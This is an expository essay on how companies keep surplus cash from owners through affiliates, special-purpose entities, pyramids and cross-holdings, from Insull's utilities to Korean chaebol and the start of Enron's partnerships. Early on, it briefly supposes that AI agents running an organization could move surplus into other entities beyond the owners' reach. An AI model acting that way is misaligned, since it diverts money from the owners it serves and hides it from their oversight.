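# Off-balance-sheet entities and affiliated companies as places to keep surplus from owners

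## Payout rules and the boundaries of a firm's accounts

A company's surplus is the cash left after it has funded every investment worth making. Owners generally want that cash, and managers often prefer to keep it. A payout rule, which may be a law, a clause in the company's charter or a contract, requires managers to pay out some of the surplus or limits how much they may hold back. Each rule has a scope, the set of entities whose surplus is covered. Few large companies consist of a single entity. They own subsidiaries, sponsor trusts and partnerships, and trade with firms that their managers or main shareholders control. Moving cash from an entity inside the scope to one outside it reduces the payout, even if the same people still decide how to spend the money.

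In an AI-run organization, where AI agents make the daily decisions, including those about money, agents with authority to sign contracts and move funds could also place surplus in other entities, much as managers have. Whether they would want to is debatable, since nearly all the evidence concerns people.

### Why owners want the surplus paid out

The standard account comes from *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), in which the American economist Michael Jensen called surplus "free cash flow". He defined it as the cash flow left over after a firm has funded every project with a positive net present value. A project has a positive net present value if its future returns, discounted at the firm's cost of capital, are worth more than the project costs. By this definition, reinvesting free cash flow loses money for the owners.

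Managers have several reasons to reinvest surplus cash instead of paying it out. A bigger firm gives them more resources to command. Their pay tended to rise with sales, and firms that rewarded middle managers by promotion needed growth to create the posts. Managers who fund projects with internal cash also avoid having to explain them to investors who can refuse. Jensen cited a study of 12 large companies by Gordon Donaldson, who concluded that their managers were maximizing "corporate wealth", the cash, credit and other purchasing power at management's disposal, rather than the value of the firm. Owners lose even without theft, because the money goes into poor projects and slack.

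Jensen's main case was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold from 1973 to the late 1970s, giving the companies large amounts of cash just as falling consumption and rising costs meant that the industry had to shrink. In 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion, 28 percent of the total for the top 200 firms in one business magazine's survey. They kept drilling even though, by estimates Jensen cited, each dollar spent on exploration and development produced future cash flows worth between less than 60 cents and 90 cents. They also bought businesses they knew little about, such as the retailer Marcor, acquired by Mobil, and the office-equipment maker Vydec, acquired by Exxon. Jensen partly blamed bad luck for the poor results of such purchases, but the stock-market evidence is harder to explain that way. Oil companies' share prices tended to fall when they announced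 more exploration between 1975 and 1981 and to rise when they announced less, whereas industrial firms' share prices tended to react the opposite way to investment announcements.

Jensen considered a higher dividend a weak remedy because managers can cut it later. Debt binds them more tightly, because a firm that borrows and gives the proceeds to its shareholders must pay interest and principal out of future cash, and creditors can take it to bankruptcy court if it stops. The loan contract therefore acts as a payout rule. Jensen recommended such borrowing for firms with large cash flows and poor prospects. He thought it mattered less for fast-growing firms, which have no free cash flow and regularly face the scrutiny of the capital markets.

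*Dividend Policy, Agency Costs, and Earned Equity* (DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Stulz, 2004) estimates that the 25 largest long-standing dividend payers of 2002 would have held $1.8 trillion in cash, or 51 percent of their total assets, if they had never paid dividends. They actually held $160 billion. The estimate measures how much cash managers would have controlled, not how much of it they would have wasted.

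Jensen's argument remains the starting point for work on payouts. DeAngelo, Kahle and Skinner (2025), in *Agency cost of free cash flow, capital allocation, and payouts*, credit it with transforming the subject, and Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, rejects the claim, common in obituaries, that Jensen later recanted. But the argument does not explain every payout. In the model of *max EPS Payout Policy*, a chief executive who wants the highest earnings per share will return cash whenever the available projects yield too little, even without outside pressure. Farre-Mensa, Michaely and Schmalz (2025), in *Financing Payouts*, point out that firms often pay shareholders while raising money from outside investors. For anyone drafting a payout rule, this means that a generous payout is poor proof that the surplus has left the firm, because managers can borrow to make the payment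 and keep the cash.

### What a separate entity does

Moving surplus out of a rule's scope requires somewhere to put it, and a separate legal entity is inexpensive to set up. It can own assets, sign contracts and owe debts in its own name. The legal scholars Hansmann and Kraakman (2000) argue in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* that the essential feature of such an entity is that its own creditors have a claim on its assets ahead of its owners' personal creditors. In an ordinary corporation, limited liability also prevents the corporation's creditors from claiming the shareholders' personal property.

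Hansmann and Kraakman give the example of a company that runs hotels and oil fields. It can operate them as divisions of one corporation or put each in a subsidiary under a holding company. The assets are the same in both cases, and the parent's board has complete control, but the position of creditors changes. A firm that supplies linen to the hotels can judge the hotel trade but knows nothing about oil. If the hotels are a separate company, the supplier can ignore the oil business and offer better terms. Hansmann and Kraakman also warn that if the hotel company approaches insolvency, the holding company might move the hotel company's assets to itself or the oil company and leave the hotel's creditors with nothing. Courts have doctrines against this, but they work imperfectly.

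The example matters for surplus mainly because the board still decides what happens to the assets after the hotels are incorporated separately, even though doing so changes who can claim them.

### Ordinary reasons for having one

Most separate entities are not used to keep cash from owners. This is true even of special-purpose entities (SPEs), the companies, trusts and partnerships that firms create for one narrow task, such as owning an asset and borrowing against it. After a financial crisis in which SPEs figured heavily, international banking, securities and insurance supervisors still judged them "not inherently problematic" in the Joint Forum's *Report on Special Purpose Entities* (2009). The supervisors blamed poor risk management and users who misunderstood the risks.

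Securitization is the best-known use. A lender sells a pool of loans to an SPE, which pays for them by issuing securities and pays the investors from the borrowers' repayments. Kavanagh (2003), in *The Uses and Abuses of Structured Finance*, describes how General Motors' finance arm did this with car loans. Investors took on the risk that car buyers would default, but not the other risks that move a carmaker's shares, such as steel prices and labour costs. Gorton and Souleles (2007), in *Special Purpose Vehicles and Securitization*, describe such vehicles as "robot firms" that have no employees or premises, follow rules fixed in advance, and are designed so that in practice they cannot go bankrupt. Their debt should be cheaper because lenders need no compensation for the costs of a bankruptcy.

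Gorton and Souleles tested this account on credit card securitizations. Riskier firms generally securitized more, as the theory predicts. Investors also demanded higher yields when the sponsor was riskier, even after allowing for the quality of the card debts. These higher yields make sense if investors don't see the vehicle as standing alone, but expect the sponsor to rescue it if it fails, even without a legal duty to do so. In that case, the firm extends further than its contracts imply.

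In project finance, a separate company reduces the free cash flow problem Jensen described, because its cash does not mix with the sponsor's and outsiders can follow it. A sponsor sets up a company to build and own one power plant or toll road, and lenders lend to that company alone. The lenders control the accounts that receive its revenue, and a "waterfall" contract sets the order of payments, sometimes requiring faster repayment when there is spare cash. Subramanian, Tung and Wang (2008), in *Law, Agency Costs and Project Finance*, report average debt of 70 percent in project companies, against 33.1 percent in other firms of similar size. Comparing loans across 39 countries, they found project finance more common where the law gave outside investors weaker protection against stealing by insiders, and the effect was larger in industries with more free cash flow.

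Firms also use subsidiaries to ring-fence a risk, confining it to one entity with its own capital. Kavanagh gives the examples of energy companies that isolated their trading operations and of "captive" insurers, which companies have set up since the 1970s to insure themselves. The parent pays premiums to a wholly owned insurer, which invests the money and pays the parent's claims. Kavanagh says one advantage is that the money for future losses sits in a separate company, where nobody can spend it on something else. A captive therefore collects payments from its parent and accumulates cash for a legitimate purpose.

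### How consolidation puts the group back together

Each entity keeps its own accounts, so a payment from one to another appears as an expense in the first and income in the second, although no money has left the group. Consolidated accounts remove this effect by treating a parent and the entities it controls as one company. The accountant adds up their assets, debts, income and expenses, then cancels whatever they owe or have paid each other. A premium paid to a wholly owned captive insurer disappears from the combined profit, and any cash the captive still holds counts as the group's cash.

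The surplus that a payout rule covers depends on which entities are included in the firm's accounts. Gorton and Souleles treat this as a version of an old question in economics, whether a "firm" includes the vehicles it sponsors. The answer is easy for a wholly owned subsidiary but not for a trust with an independent trustee and almost no capital, and accountants rewrote the tests of control after 2001. The Joint Forum noted in 2009 that transactions using special purpose entities could stay off the balance sheet in some jurisdictions even though they mostly stayed on it in others.

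Consolidation is a reporting method and moves no cash between entities. It brings another entity's surplus under a payout rule only if the rule refers to the consolidated accounts, and dividend law does not always refer to them.

### A fee of 50

If a firm has a surplus of 100 and must pay its owners 60 percent of the surplus in its own accounts, the owners receive 60 and the managers keep 40. But if the managers first have the firm pay a fee of 50, for nothing of value, to an affiliate they control, the firm's accounts show a surplus of only 50. The owners then receive 30, and the managers have 20 in the firm plus 50 in the affiliate.

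| | No fee | Fee of 50, rule uses the firm's own accounts | Fee of 50, rule uses accounts that include the affiliate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus counted | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Payout to owners | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Left in the firm | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Left in the affiliate | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| Under managers' control | 40 | 70 | 40 |

In the last column the firm owes 60 and has only 50, so it must fetch 10 back from the affiliate.

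With a surplus *S*, a payout rate *p* and a fee *F*, owners receive *p*(*S* − *F*) and managers control (1 − *p*)*S* + *pF*. Each unit of fee shifts *p* units from owners to managers, so managers gain more by getting around the rule when the payout rate is higher. A fee of 50 shifts 30 at a rate of 60 percent, but only 5 at a rate of 10 percent.

The arithmetic assumes that the fee buys nothing. If the affiliate did work worth 50, the firm never had more than 50 of surplus and a payout of 30 is correct. The two cases can be hard to tell apart. For example, a premium paid to a captive insurer that is somewhat too high looks much like a fair one. The arithmetic also depends on the payment being a fee, which is an expense and lowers profit. A loan of 50 to the affiliate would leave profit at 100, so it would reduce the payout only under a rule based on cash.

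The last column also assumes that the affiliate belongs in the consolidated accounts, which is true if the firm controls it. But if the managers control it personally, through their own shares or a friendly trustee, the firm may have no control to report, and the consolidated accounts can leave the affiliate out entirely. Owners then have to rely on related-party rules, which require a firm to disclose its dealings with people and entities tied to it by ownership, control, management or family. How much the owners have lost also depends on who owns the affiliate. If the firm does, the 50 is still theirs, though out of reach, but if the managers do, the owners have lost it, which economists call tunnelling.

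### Debt, losses and surplus

A firm can use an outside entity to keep debt, losses or surplus out of its accounts. When the entity borrows money for the firm to use, the firm looks safer than it is. When the firm transfers a bad investment to the entity at an inflated price, it delays reporting the loss. The example involves surplus.

The famous scandals mostly concern debt and losses. According to Kavanagh, many of the vehicles used by Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, served to hide debt, hide or delay the effect of poor investments, and manipulate revenue on certain derivatives trades. Enron's managers wanted the company to look richer than it was, whereas managers who shelter surplus want their company to look poorer, so anyone applying the lessons of Enron to sheltered surplus should explain why they hold.

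Off-balance-sheet entities and affiliated companies can keep surplus from owners because insiders effectively control them, but the accounts outsiders rely on exclude them. A test based on who controls an entity would bring it back into those accounts, whatever it holds.

Surplus hidden in an affiliate is probably harder to detect than hidden debt or losses. Debt falls due and losses eventually need cash, so a firm that conceals enough of either tends to fail publicly, and creditors and courts then go through its records. Surplus in an affiliate has no due date, and the firm that paid it away stays solvent and seems only a little less profitable than its rivals, which shareholders may blame on mediocre management. If this reasoning is right, known cases understate how often managers shelter surplus, and nobody can estimate from the scandals by how much. Rules that accountants wrote with hidden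 borrowing in mind may also miss an entity full of cash, because it may have no lenders and plenty of capital, and so show none of the usual signs.

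## Pyramids and cross-holdings, from the 1920s to today's business groups

The American electricity industry of the 1920s is an early, well-documented case of affiliated companies moving money beyond the reach of a rule. State commissions set a local electric company's prices to cover its costs plus a fixed rate of profit. But most commissions had no authority over the holding companies that owned the local company's shares, often from another state. *The Great Pyramids of America* (Kandel, Kosenko and colleagues, 2013) reports that 19 groups controlled 90 percent of the companies generating electricity by 1930. The price rules protected customers rather than owners, but like a payout rule that counts only one entity, they did not cover money that reached the parent.

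### How a small stake controls a long chain

A pyramid is a chain of companies in which each controls the next. Suppose a family owns 51 percent of the voting shares of company A, A owns 51 percent of B, and B owns 51 percent of C, which runs the business. The family elects A's board, A's board uses A's shares to elect B's, and B's board elects C's. But if C pays a dividend of 100 and the companies above it pass everything on, the family receives 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51 × 100, or 13.3. Outside shareholders in the three companies receive the other 86.7 and cannot outvote the family in any of them. With six levels, the family's share would fall to 1.8 percent.

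Borrowing and issuing non-voting shares reduce the necessary stake further. Suppose C has assets of 1,000, and each company raises half its capital from bonds and non-voting preferred shares. B then needs 255 to buy 51 percent of C's voting shares, A needs 65 to buy 51 percent of B's, and the family needs 16.6 to buy 51 percent of A's.

The debt also magnifies gains and losses. If C earns 80 a year and each company pays 6 percent on its bonds and preferred shares and passes on the rest, the family earns 22 percent on its money. If C's earnings fall by a quarter, the family's return drops to 6 percent. If they fall by more than about a third, A can't make its fixed payments, even though C can still easily make its own.

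Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's electric company, built the most famous such structure. From about 1912 he used a holding company, Middle West Utilities, to buy power companies outside Chicago, and by the mid-1920s his companies served 32 states. *From Insull to Enron* (Cudahy and Henderson, 2005) estimates that he controlled over half a billion dollars of investment with less than $30 million of equity. Other writers it cites estimate his fortune at $150 million and his empire at $3 billion. The totals conflict, but both pairs of figures imply a stake of about 5 or 6 percent.

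### What Insull did with the cash

In 1928 Insull learned that Cyrus Eaton, a Cleveland financier, had quietly bought several times as many shares in Insull's companies as Insull himself owned. Insull responded by putting two more holding companies on top of the pyramid, Insull Utility Investments and Corporation Securities of Chicago, and each owned a large minority of the other's shares. The purpose of Insull Utility Investments, according to a press release, was to keep the existing management in place.

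Insull also began paying dividends in new shares instead of cash, which let the companies keep their cash for expansion. In 1929 an auditor objected that the companies inflated their distributions of profit by counting these shares at market value. Insull complained that the auditor should have consulted him first, and got his way. If a payout rule required a dividend without specifying cash, a company could comply by issuing new shares, which give the owners nothing they did not already own.

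In 1930 Insull agreed to buy Eaton's shares for $56 million, against the advice of his closest associates. Cudahy and Henderson report that he financed the purchase for a time with loans from other companies in the group to the two companies at the top. The loans used cash from businesses with many thousands of outside investors to help keep Insull in charge, and those businesses needed the money back for construction.

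Electric utilities' revenue fell by only 6 percent in the Depression, compared with 63 percent for manufacturers, but the holding companies had so much debt that this was enough to bring them down by 1932. By one calculation that Cudahy and Henderson cite, investors eventually lost $638 million, or 24 percent of the value of their Insull securities. Almost all the losses were in the holding companies and investment trusts, while the companies that produced electricity largely survived.

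### Service fees and hidden costs

Insull's story is mostly about control and debt. Electric Bond and Share, a holding company whose system accounted for 14 percent of the country's electricity, is a closer parallel to sheltered surplus. Ganson Purcell, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gave Congress the figures for Bond and Share's Pennsylvania company in *Statement of Ganson Purcell* (1946). Between 1920 and 1939, the Pennsylvania company paid about $11 million in service fees to Bond and Share and its service subsidiaries. Bond and Share estimated its profit on those fees at $4.3 million, or 39 percent.

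Under cost-plus regulation, customers had to cover the local company's costs, including any inflated fee. The local company could therefore stay within its permitted profit while the group earned more. The fee also left less profit for any outside shareholders of the local company. It is harder to determine whether the other 61 cents bought useful engineering and management at a fair price, since the local company did not choose its supplier in an open market.

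Purcell also produced a 1927 internal memorandum in which a lawyer who later became Bond and Share's president recommended "scrambling" several reorganizations together so that Pennsylvania's commission could not work out what any one property had cost. The financial expert behind the plan wrote in the margin that he didn't see how the commission would find the original costs anyway, because they were on the books of an affiliate. The affiliate was a Delaware corporation that kept its books in New York. The Pennsylvania company emerged from the reorganizations with about $85 million added to the recorded value of its property. Federal investigators later traced only $37 million of that to original cost.

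Purcell was defending his agency's powers against proposals to weaken them, so he had reason to choose a bad case. The memorandum is still strong evidence because it came from the company's own files and discusses concealment as a practical problem. Pennsylvania's commission had full authority over the local company's accounts, but without the parent's accounts it could not tell what the entries meant.

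### The 1935 Act and the end of American pyramids

The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 directed the SEC to limit each utility system to two layers of holding companies above the operating companies. It banned holding companies from borrowing from their subsidiaries, as Insull's had done. It also required subsidiaries to provide services to one another at cost, divided fairly among the companies served. In the previous section's example, this rule would have reduced the fee of 50, charged for no service, to zero.

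The Act also defined control broadly, so an entity was not exempt just because its parent's stake was below half. A company that held 10 percent of a utility's votes counted as its holding company unless it persuaded the SEC otherwise. The SEC could add anyone who had a "controlling influence" over a utility through other means. For some dealings, it could also count as an affiliate any person whose relationship with the company made honest bargaining between them unlikely.

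Congress was worried because parent companies were draining their subsidiaries through dividends, the opposite of hoarding, so the Act let the SEC block dividends paid out of capital. A payout rule would instead require companies to pay dividends, but enforcing it would take the same information about who controls whom.

Enforcement was slow. The companies challenged the Act's constitutionality, and the SEC began its main proceedings only in 1940, two years after the Supreme Court upheld the registration provisions. By June 1945, according to Purcell, holding companies had parted with 342 subsidiaries with total assets of $4.3 billion. Congress repealed the Act in 2005.

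Kandel and colleagues traced the owners and subsidiaries of 2,743 firms between 1926 and 1950. They found more than 50 pyramidal groups in the 1930s and 1940s, only about a fifth of them in utilities, and nearly all had disappeared by 1950. The 1935 Act can't explain why groups in manufacturing or railroads disappeared, so Kandel and colleagues point to several reforms working together.

The most direct measure, from 1935, was a tax on dividends paid between companies. It applied at every level, so longer chains paid more. At an illustrative rate of 10 percent, a dividend of 100 that climbs three levels is reduced to 72.9. A parent that owned more than 85 percent of a subsidiary could avoid the tax, and many parents raised their stakes above that figure in the 1940s. The Investment Company Act of 1940 may also have encouraged larger stakes, because it exempted holding companies that owned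 more than half of the firms they controlled. The timing fits both explanations, but Kandel and colleagues admit they cannot measure the effect of the 1940 law.

### Rings, and assets that count twice

Someone building a pyramid needs at least some money to buy the top company, but directors can control a ring of cross-holdings, in which companies own one another's shares, without investing any money of their own. Suppose A owns 51 percent of B, B owns 51 percent of C, and C owns 51 percent of A. A's directors elect B's board, B's directors elect C's, and C's directors elect A's. Outside shareholders own the remaining 49 percent of each company. Every dollar that leaves the ring as a dividend goes to these outsiders, because the companies hold all the other shares. But under ordinary majority voting, the outsiders could not replace any of the boards, even if they all voted together.

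The directors in this example do not need to own any shares. If the companies also bought the outsiders' shares, the ring would have no human owner. Legal scholars later considered this arrangement for companies run by software.

A controller usually combines some shares of its own with cross-holdings. Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000), in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, work out the simplest case. A controller owns a fraction *s* of each of two companies, and each company owns a fraction *h* of the other. If *s* + *h* is more than half, the controller has a majority of the votes in both companies, but its share of their cash flow is only *s*/(1 − *h*). If it owns 5 percent directly and the cross-holdings are 46 percent, it has 51 percent of the votes and 9.3 percent of the cash flow.

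Real groups are less tidy than a simple pyramid. In the 1990s the Charoen Pokphand group of Thailand directly owned 33 percent of its main listed company, CP Feedmill, and only 9 percent of another, Bangkok Agro-Industrial. But Feedmill owned 60 percent of Bangkok Agro-Industrial, so most of the group's control of that company came through Feedmill. Bangkok Agro-Industrial in turn owned 5 percent of Feedmill.

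Cross-holdings can also make companies look bigger than they are. Suppose two firms each have 100 of real assets and each owns half of the other. If both record these shares at their full underlying value, each firm's total *V* must satisfy *V* = 100 + *V*/2, which gives *V* = 200. Together they report 400 but have only 200 of real assets. Outside shareholders own the other half of each firm, so their claims total 200, which matches the real assets. If each firm owned 90 percent of the other, each would report 1,000.

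Consolidated accounts remove the excess by cancelling the shares that the firms own in each other. But neither firm owns more than half of the other, so a consolidation test based on majority ownership would leave their accounts separate. Separate accounts would weaken a payout rule that lets firms keep cash in proportion to their size. If the limit were 10 percent of reported assets, each firm could keep 20 in cash instead of 10.

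### Why controllers with small stakes keep surplus

Shareholders in a widely held company can sometimes remove wasteful managers through a takeover. A majority owner can't be removed this way, but bears most of the losses from its own bad decisions. Bebchuk and colleagues argue that a controller with a small stake escapes both restraints.

Suppose the controller has a fraction *α* of a firm's cash flow and can use the firm's cash to buy an asset at price *P*. The asset is worth *V* in total, including a private benefit *B* that only the controller enjoys, such as contracts for its other businesses. If the firm buys the asset, the controller receives its share of the ordinary value plus the whole private benefit, *α*(*V* − *B*) + *B*. If the firm pays the money out instead, the controller receives *αP*. It therefore prefers to buy whenever

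*P* < *V* + *B*(1 − *α*)/*α*.

If an asset is worth 100, including a private benefit of 5 to the controller, a controller with half the cash flow will let the firm pay up to 105 for it. The family at the top of the three-level pyramid, with 13.3 percent, will let the firm pay almost 133, and a controller with 10 percent will let it pay 145. The private benefit stays the same, but other shareholders bear more of the cost as the controller's share falls. Bebchuk and colleagues note that laws and a controller's reputation may prevent some of these purchases, so the formula describes an incentive and does not predict how much a particular family will waste.

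A pyramid can also retain surplus while every company in it obeys a payout rule. Suppose C has a surplus of 100, and the law requires each company to pay out 60 percent of its surplus, including dividends from subsidiaries. C pays 60, but 30.6 of this goes to B. B pays out 60 percent of what it receives, part of it to A, and A pays out 60 percent of what it receives from B. Shareholders outside the three companies, including the family, receive 44. The companies keep 56, compared with 40 if the rule applied to the group's consolidated surplus.

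| Company | Surplus received | Kept (40 percent) | Paid to the company above | Paid to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 100 | 40 | 30.6 | 29.4 |
| B | 30.6 | 12.2 | 9.4 | 9.0 |
| A | 9.4 | 3.7 | none | 5.6 |
| Total | | 56 | | 44 |

Many controllers own large stakes at every level of their pyramids, so gaining control with a small stake can't be the only reason to build one. *A Theory of Pyramidal Ownership and Family Business Groups* (Almeida and Wolfenzon, 2006) offers another explanation based on retained earnings, the profits a firm has not paid out. A family that wants to start a new firm can use all the retained earnings of a firm it already controls, including the part that would otherwise go to outside shareholders.

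Suppose the family owns 51 percent of an existing firm with 100 in retained cash, and a new business costs 100. If the old firm pays the cash out, the family receives 51 and must raise 49 from new investors. If the old firm sets up the new business as a subsidiary, the family can use the full 100. In return, it must share with the old firm's other shareholders any profit from the new business that it does not divert.

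Whether the family benefits from this arrangement depends on how much it expects to take for itself. Suppose the new business will produce 120 and the family will divert 40. New investors who expect this will want 61 percent of the shares in return for their 49, because only 80 will be left to share. The family would then be 20 better off than if it kept its dividend. Through the pyramid, it diverts 40 and receives 51 percent of the remaining 80, which leaves it almost 30 better off. The old firm's other shareholders give up a dividend of 49 and receive only 39.2.

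If the family diverts nothing, the pyramid leaves it only about 10 ahead, and it does better by taking the dividend and raising outside money. In this example, both methods leave the family equally well off when it diverts 20. This matches Almeida and Wolfenzon's 2005 draft, in which pyramids are attractive to the family when outside funds cost more than internal ones and the family is likely to divert a large part of the new firm's payoff.

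The theory connects pyramids with surplus more closely than the arithmetic of voting does. The new business in the example is worth more than it costs, so if the firm had to fund it itself, Jensen would not have called the 100 free cash flow. But the outside shareholders would have been better off with a dividend. A rule that covers only cash with no profitable use would not cover this transfer.

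### Looking for tunnelling

Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan (2002), in *Ferreting Out Tunneling*, tested whether Indian business groups moved profits towards the firms in which the controlling family held the largest stakes. Company accounts don't identify disguised transfers, so the researchers traced them using industry-wide changes in profit. In a good year for steel, for example, the profits of an independent steelmaker of a given size should rise by a predictable amount. If the profits of a group's steelmaker rise by less, while another company in the group unconnected to steel does unexpectedly well, money has probably moved between them.

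They found this pattern, and the money tended to go from firms in which the family had small cash-flow rights to firms in which it had large ones. Much of it passed through non-operating items, the income and charges outside a firm's ordinary business. The direction of the transfers helps to distinguish tunnelling from mutual insurance. Firms that insure each other also share gains and losses, but they have no reason to favour those in which the family owns more. Siegel and Choudhury (2012) argued in *A Reexamination of Tunneling and Business Groups* that group and independent firms compete in different ways, and that the method can misclassify these differences as tunnelling.

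The evidence from China is more direct. Jiang, Lee and Yue (2010), in *Tunneling through Intercorporate Loans*, found that controlling shareholders took billions of yuan from hundreds of listed companies between 1996 and 2006. The companies recorded the money as loans under "other receivables", a balance-sheet heading for miscellaneous sums owed to them. Since a loan does not lower profit, a payout rule based on profit would still require a dividend, but the cash to pay it might be gone. Profit would fall only when the company admitted that the shareholder would not repay.

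Even a genuine cash dividend may stay mostly within a group. Gopalan, Nanda and Seru (2014), in *Internal Capital Market and Dividend Policies*, found that group firms' dividends help finance investment in other firms in the same group. A parent that owns 51 percent of a subsidiary receives 51 of every 100 the subsidiary pays out and can put that money into another affiliate. The subsidiary reports a payout of 100, although only 49 has left the group. This is fairer to outside shareholders than a hidden loan, since they receive their full share of each payment, but individual companies' dividends are still a poor measure of how much surplus a group has released.

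### Groups as a substitute for capital markets

Moving cash between affiliates can make economic sense. Where banks lend mainly to friends, courts enforce contracts badly or investors can't trust published accounts, a promising new firm may be unable to raise outside money. A group can fund it from the profits of an older business. Kandel and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, describe how groups also train managers, provide member firms with goods of reliable quality and support them through bad years. A family known for fair dealing may also attract outside investors who would avoid an unknown independent firm.

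The American utilities offer some support for this view. Small towns needed expensive equipment, and holding companies could raise money more cheaply and send engineers to the towns that lacked them. The economist James Bonbright, whom Cudahy and Henderson quote, accepted these advantages in 1940 but concluded that unsound finance had just about cancelled them. The holding companies he was judging had grown through the stock-market boom of the 1920s, when they bid against each other for local utilities at very high prices.

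An internal capital market and tunnelling can produce the same entry in the accounts, because in both a company with spare cash sends it to an affiliate. The payment serves investors if the affiliate has a good project and the company that provided the cash gets a fair return. This complicates a payout rule, because the same cash may be surplus for one company and needed investment for the group. Measuring surplus across the group would let it fund the good project, but wouldn't compensate outside shareholders who own shares in the company that provided the cash but not in the one that received it. Those shareholders also need rules on the terms of the transfer.

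The case for business groups weakens as markets develop. Kandel and colleagues point out that the groups may still survive, because a family that controls a large part of an economy can lobby against reforms that would make its group less useful.

### Breaking the links

The simplest remedy for a ring is to stop subsidiaries from voting their parent's shares. Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, bars a company from voting its shares in a corporation that directly or indirectly owns a majority of the company's own voting shares. In the ring of three, A controls C through B, so C cannot vote its shares in A. For the same reason, A cannot vote its shares in B, and B cannot vote its shares in C. The outsiders, who own 49 percent of each company, then hold all the valid votes.

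The Delaware rule no longer applies to the ring if the companies reduce their cross-holdings to 30 percent. A 30 percent block can still control a company because many small shareholders do not vote, and Kandel and colleagues say 20 percent is often enough. Japan and Korea use lower thresholds, 25 percent and 10 percent, but their rules apply mainly to pairs of companies and may not cover a longer ring of partly owned ones. A voting ban also does not require the companies to sell the shares. They have still spent cash on each other's shares that they could have paid to their owners, though the owners can now elect directors who will sell them.

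From the 1980s, Korean competition law barred affiliates in the large family groups, the chaebol, from owning shares in each other, but three affiliates could still form a ring in which each owned shares in the next. An amendment that took effect in July 2014 barred large groups from creating new rings but let existing ones remain. Hyundai Motor Group still had one in 2025. The parts maker Hyundai Mobis owned just over a fifth of Hyundai Motor, which owned about a third of Kia, which owned just under a fifth of Mobis.

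More recent Korean reforms concentrate on directors. In July 2025 the National Assembly amended the Commercial Act so that directors owe their duty of loyalty to shareholders as well as to the company. Previously, directors who approved a merger on terms that favoured the controlling family could argue that the company had lost nothing. Another amendment that summer required large listed companies to allow cumulative voting, which lets shareholders put all their votes on one candidate. Outsiders with 49 percent of the votes could then elect two of a board's five directors, who could ask questions but would not have the majority needed to order a dividend.

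A further amendment in 2026 generally requires companies to cancel treasury shares, which they have bought back from investors. These shares carry no votes while the company holds them, but regain them if the company sells the shares to an ally. Cancelling them prevents management from using the firm's cash to build a block of friendly votes. Korean courts have had little time to interpret the new duty to shareholders, so its effect on transfers within groups is still uncertain.

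In Japan, American occupation authorities broke up the family pyramids after the Second World War and dispersed their shares. Kandel and colleagues describe how firms later exchanged shares with each other, partly to protect themselves from hostile takeovers, and formed the groups known as keiretsu. No single firm needed a large stake. If 18 companies each own 3 percent of every other, each company's 17 partners together hold 51 percent of it, but no single holding comes near the threshold for a voting ban or a consolidation test.

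Japanese regulators have relied mainly on disclosure and pressure to unwind these holdings. Under the Corporate Governance Code, listed companies have been expected since 2015 to publish their policy on cross-holdings, and boards have been expected since 2018 to assess every year whether each one is worth its cost. Companies can decline to follow the code if they explain why. In 2024 the largest non-life insurers promised their regulator they would sell all such holdings over several years, and the sales are still in progress in 2026. When a company sells its cross-holdings, it holds cash instead of shares, and its owners receive none of that cash until the company pays it out.

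## Enron's special-purpose entities, 1993–2001

Counting votes could usually identify who controlled a pyramid, because the families and financiers who built pyramids held shares in them. The energy company Enron instead kept entities off its books by arranging for someone else to own them. The accounting rules of the 1990s let Enron leave out an entity's debts if an outsider controlled the entity and supplied a small part of its capital. In several cases the outsider worked on Enron's finance staff, and most of the money came from Enron or its bankers.

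The fullest account of these deals is the *Report of Investigation* (2002) by Powers, Troubh and Winokur, three members of Enron's board. William Powers, a law school dean, and Raymond Troubh joined the board to carry out the inquiry. Herbert Winokur had been a director throughout, so he took no part in judging the board. The three could not compel testimony, and the main participants refused to explain themselves, so the findings are much stronger on what the documents record than on people's motives.

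### The 3 percent rule

Enron grew quickly in the late 1990s by investing in assets that would bring in little cash for years. It already had a lot of debt, and more borrowing could have lost it the investment-grade credit rating that its energy trading depended on. Selling new shares would have lowered its earnings per share. Enron could avoid both problems by using separate entities, which could borrow in their own names, often with Enron guaranteeing the loans.

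The rule for SPEs grew largely out of leasing. An SPE would borrow money, buy a building and lease it to a company, which then had the use of the building without showing the debt. Enron financed its headquarters this way. Accountants presumed that a company should consolidate an SPE that it sponsored or had transferred assets to. The company could overcome this presumption by meeting two conditions:

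- An independent owner had to invest equity of at least 3 percent of the SPE's assets and keep it at risk throughout the deal.
- The independent owner had to control the SPE.

Suppose an SPE has assets of 100, funded by 3 from an outside investor and a bank loan of 97 that the sponsor guarantees. If the assets fall to 80, the investor loses 3 and the sponsor must cover the other 17. The sponsor bears nearly all the risk, but its balance sheet shows none of the debt, which is about 32 dollars for each dollar of outside equity.

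The SEC's staff treated 3 percent as a minimum, and a particular SPE might need more. An outsider's money did not count toward the 3 percent if someone had guaranteed the outsider against losing it. Accountants had to judge whether the control condition was met, and they borrowed guidance from the rules on partnerships. Standard-setters replaced the 3 percent test after Enron's collapse.

### JEDI and Chewco

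In 1993 Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, formed a $500 million investment partnership called Joint Energy Development Investment, or JEDI. CalPERS contributed $250 million in cash, and Enron contributed $250 million of its own shares. Because the partners controlled JEDI jointly, Enron did not consolidate it, and reported its share of JEDI's profits and losses but none of JEDI's debt.

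In 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS to join a second, larger partnership but believed that CalPERS would not invest in both at once. They agreed on a price of $383 million for CalPERS's interest in the first partnership, JEDI. Buying out its only partner would have forced Enron to consolidate JEDI, so Enron needed a new partner by the end of the year.

Andrew Fastow, the head of Enron's finance group and later its chief financial officer, offered to manage and invest in the new partner, Chewco. Lawyers told him that Enron would have to disclose his role to shareholders. Michael Kopper, who reported to Fastow, took his place. Kopper was junior enough that Enron did not have to disclose his role, but the company's code of conduct still required approval from the chairman, Kenneth Lay. Powers and colleagues found no sign that Lay had given it.

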